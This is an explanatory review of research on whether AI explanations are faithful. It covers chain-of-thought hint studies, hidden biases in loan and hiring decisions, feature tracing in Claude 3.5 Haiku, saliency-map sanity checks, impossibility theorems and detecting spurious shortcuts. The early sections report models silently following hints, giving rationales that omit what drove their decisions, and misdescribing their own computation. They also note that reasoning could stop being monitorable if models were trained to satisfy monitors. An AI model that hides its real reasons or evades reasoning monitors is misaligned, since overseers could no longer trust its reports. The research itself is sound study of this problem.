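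All 11 models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed one usually wrote out the calculation. Dhoot's results agree with earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. Their explanation is that a model sometimes needs to write out the steps to do the calculation, which makes the text part of the process, but it can follow a simple hint first and write a justification afterwards.

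The models often wrote out the steps even when they could decode the hint without doing so. Dhoot suspects that this behavior comes from their training and warns that it might disappear if developers trained models to satisfy whoever monitors the reasoning.

This is encouraging for monitoring models on difficult tasks, but less so for finding shortcuts. A model can rely on a word, a name or a hospital tag without writing out any reasoning, because using one takes no calculation.

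### Influences that nobody planted

Chains of thought leave out ordinary features of the input as well as artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reported unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) then introduced a pipeline that searches for unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggests features that might matter and edits each application to produce one version with the feature and one without. The pipeline reports a feature if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the model making the decisions cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

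Researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application without changing the finances. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision changed.

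The pipeline also found that several models favored female job applicants and that one model favored applicants who spoke Spanish. Most of the hiring effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points, too small to notice in a handful of cases. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair.

The loan example shows why a fluent rationale is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. The same debt ratio supported sensible cases for both approval and rejection, and a reader would probably have found either convincing. If a model can justify its decision equally well whether or not religion affected it, the quality of the justification is almost no help in determining whether it did.

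Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out most of what a network does. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers allowed them more text. These results are a good reason not to treat every omission as deception. But a faithful summary that omits a shortcut is no more useful than a misleading one to someone looking for that shortcut.

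### What written explanations are still useful for

A written explanation can help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second language model, the predictor, one of a model's answers and asked it to guess that model's answer to a similar case. In a heart disease task, for instance, the new patient might differ only in age. The predictor guessed once without the model's explanation and once with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

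(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 30%, because it would have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its behaviour that an outsider cannot infer from the answer.

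Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Such cases were not typical, however. In a task about predicting incomes, changes in education or occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in sex or race.

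People can also ask a model for an explanation they can test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, then ran the models on the edited text. Larger models succeeded considerably more often. Anyone with access to a model can test its claim that removing one word would change its answer, but they can't test a claim that it "weighed all the evidence".

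### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on its own explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features, many with a meaning people can recognise, replace much of the original network. They traced which features led to a particular output. Because the replacement only approximates the original, they tested their findings by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

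Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state as an intermediate step, though they also found shortcut reasoning operating alongside it.

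The researchers found that the model's explanation of how it added two-digit numbers did not match its computation. Some features estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This false explanation would still do well on the test that Mayne and colleagues used, because both methods give the right sum and a predictor who believed the explanation would expect the right answers.

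Tracing features is laborious and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### Switching off a gender shortcut

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used internal features to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender alone predicted every label. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that affected the classifier's output, then read text that activated each one. They switched off a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women. Another feature responded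 to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they judged it relevant to the task.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) switched off the gender features and then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, a classifier that used only gender would get 50% of the professions right, and its answers would match the person's gender 100% of the time. One that used only profession would get 100% of the professions right and match gender 50% of the time. The tested classifier got 88.5% of the professions right and matched gender 54.0% of the time, so little of the shortcut remained.

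The evidence on whether this beats simpler methods is mixed. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that it reduced reliance on gender more than concept bottleneck probing, which bases the classifier's decision on a list of concepts that people name in advance. Autoencoders specialised for the subject raised accuracy on professions by a further 1.7%. But *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that selecting features with a sparse linear model worked about as well on three language models, with fewer features and less computing time, so the search for a circuit may be unnecessary. Both methods start from autoencoder features, so the comparison doesn't show whether the features themselves are useful enough to justify the effort.

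Explanations help most when the data contain no counterexamples. UNMASK's screen needs cases where the cue and the label disagree, and a set of biographies with no female professors or male nurses has none. Changing the pronouns in the biographies would still expose the shortcut, but someone would have to think of gender first. A person who reads through the features can find the shortcut without already suspecting it.

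The method depends on that person's judgement of what each feature means, and Marks and colleagues say only that the two features "probably" relate to gender and to profession. Every nurse in the training data was a woman, so a feature that responds to "nurse" could also carry some information about gender.

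## Do explanations describe the model accurately?

Researchers usually don't know which features a deep network relies on, so they test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful. They can randomise the network's weights and see whether the heatmaps change, delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls, or build a network whose rule they know in advance and check the explanation against it. These tests often produce different rankings of explanation methods.

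### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if we replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. For example, the gradient of the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed heatmaps for a trained network, then randomised its weights layer by layer from the output back to the input, recomputing the heatmaps at each stage.

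Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly unchanged heatmaps even when the weights in every layer were random. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a coarser heatmap from Grad-CAM, which weights the patterns in the network's last convolutional layer by their effect on the output. The heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM alone did change, so those two methods passed the test.

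The methods that failed produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. A heatmap that neatly follows the outline of a bird may therefore reflect only the photograph. The failed methods can't show whether a network has learned to rely on a hospital tag.

With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values (measured from a baseline), which preserves the shape of the image whatever the weights are. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the prediction now often counted against it. Someone who looked only at the heatmap's brightness could easily have missed this change.

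In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, as in the handwritten-digit experiment Chaszczewicz describes. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence for the answer, although the networks had only memorised the shuffled labels.

### Deleting the features that score highest

If a heatmap is faithful, destroying the areas it ranks highest should quickly lower the network's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a test. They overwrote the top-ranked square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, recorded the output, and moved on to the next square, until they had replaced 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. Their measure is the average fall in output over all the steps,

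AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σₖ [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)],

where x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k deletions, and k runs from 0 to L.

The hospital-tag model is f = 0.2s + 0.8t, where s indicates disease and t indicates the tag, so a tagged scan of a diseased patient has an output of 1. Deleting the tag first and then the signs of disease lowers the output to 0.2 and then 0. The measure, which is the average drop in output, is therefore (0 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.6. The opposite order gives (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or 0.4. The test correctly gives the higher score to the heatmap that ranks the tag first, because the model relies more on the tag.

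LRP did best of the three methods tested on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Gradients came last, and on one collection they did worse than deleting squares in random order. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, but the test does not depend on LRP's way of dividing up the output being right.

A weakness of the test is that the output may fall simply because a photograph covered in random squares looks unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information had survived, and the first network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

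ROAR ("remove and retrain") tests an explanation method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training new networks from scratch, and measuring how much accuracy drops. By this test, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

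Retraining can also hide a shortcut that the original network used. Suppose researchers delete the tag from every scan at the first hospital and train a new network, which learns the signs of disease instead and still scores 100%. ROAR would then count the tag as unimportant, although the original network took four fifths of its output from the tag. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. ROAR is better at showing where the information in a dataset lies than which information a particular network uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR scores, so some methods may do well partly because their heatmaps are smooth.

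Deletion tests of either kind can also reward a method for highlighting suppressor variables, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

### Why the tests rank methods differently

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with a deletion test that replaces parts of an image with a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the deletion test. Binder and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to two faults in the randomisation test.

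One is that noise scores well. Researchers often compare the heatmaps from before and after randomisation with a similarity measure called SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are pure noise, the covariance and the similarity are both about zero, which counts as an excellent result on the test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so this may be part of why they pass.

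The other fault is that randomising a network's upper layers doesn't change it completely. If the lower layers pass on no signal from the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single neuron which shows that if one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When the researchers randomised one such layer, the outputs for many classes stayed close to their old values, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

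Binder and colleagues still accept that randomising a network should affect its explanations. They would use the test only to check for an effect, not to rank the methods that show one. In the version published in 2023, they write that the test "can be overinterpreted if regarded as a primary criterion". Several of them had developed LRP, which benefits from this argument, but the point about noise holds for any method. They also concede that deletion is imperfect, because the result depends on what replaces the deleted region.

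The results of randomisation tests also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as plain gradients in a modified randomisation test. A method that barely reacts to randomisation on ordinary photographs is suspect, but it may still be sensitive to the network in other settings.

### Networks whose rule is known

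Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what a network should learn, but they also have to check that the network learned it. In the chemistry experiments with planted binding rules, some networks classified every held-out molecule correctly using a rule other than the planted one.

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this question with two networks of the same design. Both answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One network is trained on grids where some red squares lie on the wrong side of the circle, so it has to take position into account. The other is trained on grids where all the red squares are on the correct side, so it can just count them.

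The network trained on the second set answered every question of that kind correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% on grids from the first set. Accuracy fell to 8% on one type of question with two reference objects and stayed at 100% on questions that didn't involve position. This is good evidence that the network had learned to ignore position.

The researchers then applied methods designed for models that combine pictures and text, and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the relevant objects. The share was about 0.44 for both networks with MultiViz, but with MultiSHAP it was higher for the network with the shortcut (0.689) than for the one that used position (0.616). A user who took a high MultiSHAP share as a sign of sound reasoning would therefore have preferred the wrong network. A third method, DIME, produced heatmaps so diffuse that they often covered the right objects by accident.

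Belsare and colleagues conclude that the methods can't distinguish real spatial reasoning from a shortcut. Their numbers support this, but some of their criteria are too strict. They treat any relevance on a red square to the right of the circle as an error, since that square isn't part of the answer. But a network has to process the square to rule it out, and moving it to the left of the circle would change the answer. They also fault a method called EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut network's predictive power to the combination of picture and text. Even the shortcut needs both, because the network has to read "red square" before it can count red squares.

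### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

The experiments do not show whether a better attribution method could solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, no method in a large and popular family can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of calculating Shapley values.

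The theorem covers methods that are complete (their scores add up to the output minus its baseline value) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The questions concern the effect of slightly changing a feature from its present value, such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

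A model f with one feature shows the difficulty. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1, completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves in between.

| Model | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f = x | 1 | output rises |
| f = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | output falls |
| f = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | no change |
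| f = x up to x = 0.5, then 1 − x | 0 | output falls |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently, and the fourth has a score of zero although its output depends on x. A reader therefore can't work out the last column from the scores alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of two error rates. Suppose a user has any rule for deciding from the scores whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of correctly clearing an insensitive model, and the sensitivity the worst-case chance of correctly flagging a sensitive one. Then

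specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof needs two main assumptions. First, the possible models must include ones that behave near the input in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart, and that are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does.

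The result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. However, the image experiments changed single pixels, and a method that fails at this might still detect a tag that covers hundreds of pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, so detecting the tag is not guaranteed either.

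Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models rank such features differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. At the first hospital, f = 0.2s + 0.8t and f = 0.8s + 0.2t both score 100%. A faithful ranking puts the tag first for one model and the disease first for the other, so retraining the network could reverse the ranking.

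*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring whole groups instead, which suits a tag whose pixels always appear together.

### Which questions remain answerable

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the standard methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. Gradients also reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change, because that is what they measure. Even for complex networks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP correctly divide the output according to their own rules, but Sarpong and Commey warn that a share of the output is not a causal effect.

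For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input. To find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε, the user tries n random values. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

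With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that for ten pixels of a watermark, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A user who already suspects a particular tag can test only that tag by comparing the scan with and without it.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

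In medicine, researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it falls on the disease. One team tested Grad-CAM this way on 668 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, using a set of 30 networks that predicted ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition. Three others, who knew which conditions were present, also outlined them to provide a human benchmark.

The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover together. A heatmap that contains a whole lesion but is four times its size scores 0.25. They also counted a hit whenever the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

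Grad-CAM did worse than the benchmark radiologists on nine of the ten conditions by each measure, and the differences in the exceptions were not statistically significant. For an enlarged heart, its average overlap was 0.275, compared with 0.712 for the radiologists, but it hit the target 90% of the time and they hit it 97% of the time. For lung lesions, its overlap was only 0.027 and its hit rate 22%, compared with about 0.42 and 86% for the radiologists.

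Grad-CAM did worst on conditions that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, partly because of its low resolution. It computed a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretched it over an image usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was roughly 140 pixels across. Such a grid can't outline a small lesion sharply, however well the network recognises it.

Poor overlap can also come from the model itself. A faithful heatmap of the tag model would overlap badly with the lung. Samek and colleagues make a similar point with a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly because of the blank space on its left. A good heatmap may therefore highlight pixels with no ink.

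Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested five versions of four explanation methods on three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. The more accurate networks tended to produce heatmaps that overlapped more with pathologists' outlines (rank correlation 0.81), which suggests that overlap depends on the network. Because the study compared only three networks, some other difference in their design could explain the correlation.

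A researcher can test whether the heatmap or the model is at fault by altering the outlined lesion and running the network again. If the output barely changes, the network was probably not using the lesion, and a heatmap that does not highlight it may be right. If the output falls sharply and the edited image still looks like a real X-ray, the heatmap has probably failed to show that the network used the lesion.

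### When methods disagree about one prediction

People who use explanations at work often get conflicting ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such conflicts.

Costa da Silva's study shows how this looks in pathology. On three example images of tumour tissue, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and SHAP stayed inside the area that pathologists had outlined, while Grad-CAM spread beyond it. SHAP's heatmaps also varied more between similar-looking pieces of tissue. The ranking of the methods depended on the test:

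| Method | Average overlap with pathologists' outlines, most accurate network |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.46 |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 |

SHAP ranked third by overlap but did best on a deletion test, in which the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.61. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research in which faithfulness matters most. The recommendation of Grad-CAM++ warrants caution because he calculated overlap only for tumours that the networks had correctly detected. The overlap scores are therefore little evidence of how the heatmaps behave when a network is wrong, which is when a pathologist would most need a warning.

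Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct. For the second model in the one-feature table, the gradient at x = 1 is −1, which means the output would fall if x rose further. The Integrated Gradients score is 1, which means the output is higher at x = 1 than at the baseline. A doctor shown a heatmap from each method would have to decide which of these two things she wanted to know before she could tell which heatmap to believe.

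## Can people use explanations to find shortcuts they did not expect?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes one of the first experiments on this question. It used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies, trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

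They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

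The explanations clearly helped, but the task was fairly easy. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and they would not have appeared in an ordinary held-out set where snow always accompanied wolves. The students also answered the questions twice, with no comparison group, so some of them might have thought of snow on a second look even without the explanations. A later study, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), addressed this problem by giving a control group heatmaps unrelated to the model. People who saw real attribution maps learned to predict the model's answers better than the control group, so the benefit did not come only from looking harder.

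Ribeiro's team also tested people without any training in machine learning. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contained clues such as author names and header information, and the other on posts without many of these clues. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers saw a few posts with the words each classifier had relied on, and were good at choosing the classifier that would do better in the real world.

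This kind of shortcut is easy to recognise when the explanation is a list of words, because anyone can see that an author's name is a poor reason to call a post atheist. The workers could also compare two classifiers, whereas an auditor often has only one and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether explanations would let her find out.

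They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each collection they linked one class to an artificial signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background). For example, they put a tag reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty class.

To check that a network had learned the signal, they calculated its spurious score. If c is the class linked to the signal and f(x) is the class that the network chooses for an image x without the signal, the score is

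P( f(x with the signal added) = c | f(x) ≠ c ).

Suppose a network places 200 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into pre-puberty. Its score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The spurious score counts only changes of class, so it can miss slight reliance on a shortcut. For example, the model f = 0.8s + 0.2t predicts disease when its output is above 0.5. Adding a tag to a healthy patient's scan raises the output from 0 to 0.2, which doesn't change the prediction. Adding a tag to a diseased patient's scan doesn't change the prediction either, so the model's spurious score is zero even though it uses the tag.

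The researchers then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the weight-randomisation tests, on which identical images score 1. They defined three measures:

- **Known signal** compares a spurious network's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for images without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone who had only such images would see nothing unusual.
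- **False alarm** compares the heatmaps of a normal and a spurious network for images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal network would seem to rely on the signal too.

The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
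| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods could highlight the tag when it was in the image, but none reliably revealed the blur, which has no outline for a heatmap to highlight.

The false alarms are a serious problem because an auditor who notices a highlighted tag and trusts the heatmap could reject a sound network. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal networks' heatmaps with the ideal map of the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for spurious ones, so the heatmaps matched the tag at least as well when the network ignored it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with watermarks.

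### Is there a suitable baseline?

Adebayo and colleagues take the cause-for-concern scores as evidence that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. This is difficult to accept without more evidence, because three of the four methods score between 0.2 and 0.4, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The heatmaps of spurious and normal networks differed, even on images without the tag.

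The rule of thumb comes from comparisons of unrelated images, which usually score far below 0.1. A better baseline would be two normal networks that started from different random weights, but the main results do not include this comparison. Without it, the published score of 0.37 for plain gradients does not show how much the shortcut changed the heatmaps. If two normal networks also scored 0.37, the shortcut would have added nothing to the usual variation, but if they scored 0.9, it would have changed the heatmaps a great deal.

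Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.75 is hard to interpret for another reason. Its heatmaps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, so they would probably look similar for almost any two networks.

Even a large difference might not help the engineer, because she has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with, and would have to tell from its heatmaps alone that something was wrong. The missing baseline weakens the claim that the heatmaps contain no warning, but it doesn't show that a person could recognise one.

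The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. They used TCAV to measure how much each network depended on named concepts. For the hand X-rays, these included the finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm, which radiologists examine to judge bone age. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps were. It did not reveal the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. This does not show that the two were the same, but it fits how TCAV works, since it tests each concept separately and these tests did not include the tag.

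They also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked images had tags if the network relied on the tags. But someone had to choose a tagged test image first. A common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image, and this could even be falsely reassuring. All the tagged training images belonged to one class, so a network that matched tags would do well on it.

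### What 200 participants decided

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge networks that classify dog breeds. The researchers told only some participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control group, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

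| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Spurious network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the spurious networks. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV did so. TCAV names the suspected signal and scores it, which is easier to interpret than a bright patch on a heatmap, but someone has to include that signal in the list of concepts to test.

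The uninformed participants did become more cautious. Their median rating of the spurious networks was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three explanations. In a hospital, that much doubt might prompt another test. But those who saw training images were equally doubtful about the normal networks, so their caution did not help them tell the two kinds of network apart.

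With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point higher for the normal networks than for the spurious ones. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the informed control group rated the spurious networks one point higher than the normal ones. The study is better evidence that people struggled than that the explanations contained nothing useful.

People can struggle to spot a model's mistakes even when the model is simple. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants had this difficulty with a linear model of house prices, even though they could see all its weights.

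### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first showed how little the cause-for-concern measure can reveal by inventing two explanation methods, an ideal one that marks a planted stripe whenever a network relies on it and a useless one that produces random noise. The ideal method should score clearly lower, because its heatmaps differ more between spurious and normal networks, but it scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

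Pure noise can also have an SSIM near zero, as in the weight-randomisation tests. But if the values in two heatmaps vary little compared with the constant in the SSIM formula, the score is close to 1 whatever they show. The scale of the heatmaps can therefore affect the score as much as their content, which is another reason to use a baseline from the same kind of network.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a practical test. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each planted signal, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on explanations from the other 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

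This design supplies the comparison that the earlier study lacked. Normal networks differ from one another too, and the classifier can succeed on new networks only by finding differences that go beyond this variation. In theory, the lowest average error a classifier can reach is

1 − D,

where error means cross-entropy measured in bits and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if the two never overlap. The trained classifiers rarely came close enough to this limit for the researchers to estimate D, so they report accuracy instead.

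The new score gave sensible results on the invented methods, with random heatmaps scoring 0.512 and ideal ones 0.823. The ideal method scored below 1 because its heatmaps for spurious and normal networks were identical when an image had no stripe and came from a class not linked to the stripe.

The researchers then tested real methods on pictures of simple shapes. The table shows the scores for images that lacked the signal but belonged to the class linked to it.

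| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 0.837 | 0.937 | 0.645 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.618 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.857 | 0.884 | 0.650 |

So the explanations contained traces of a shortcut even when the signal was missing from the image. Heatmaps for images from the other classes, also without the signal, scored lower, between 0.590 and 0.689.

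The result corrects the claim about information, but it leaves the engineer's problem largely unsolved. The researchers trained the classifier on explanations of 140 networks whose shortcuts were already known, and tested it on the same signal. The engineer has no such collection for a shortcut she hasn't thought of. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the information in the explanations, and they recommend looking for ways to extract it.

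### Comparing many explanations from one network

Both studies focus largely on images without the signal. An engineer may have only such images, for instance if all the test images come from a hospital that uses no tags. But a network learns a shortcut from its training data, so the signal must be present there, and an auditor who has those data can look for it.

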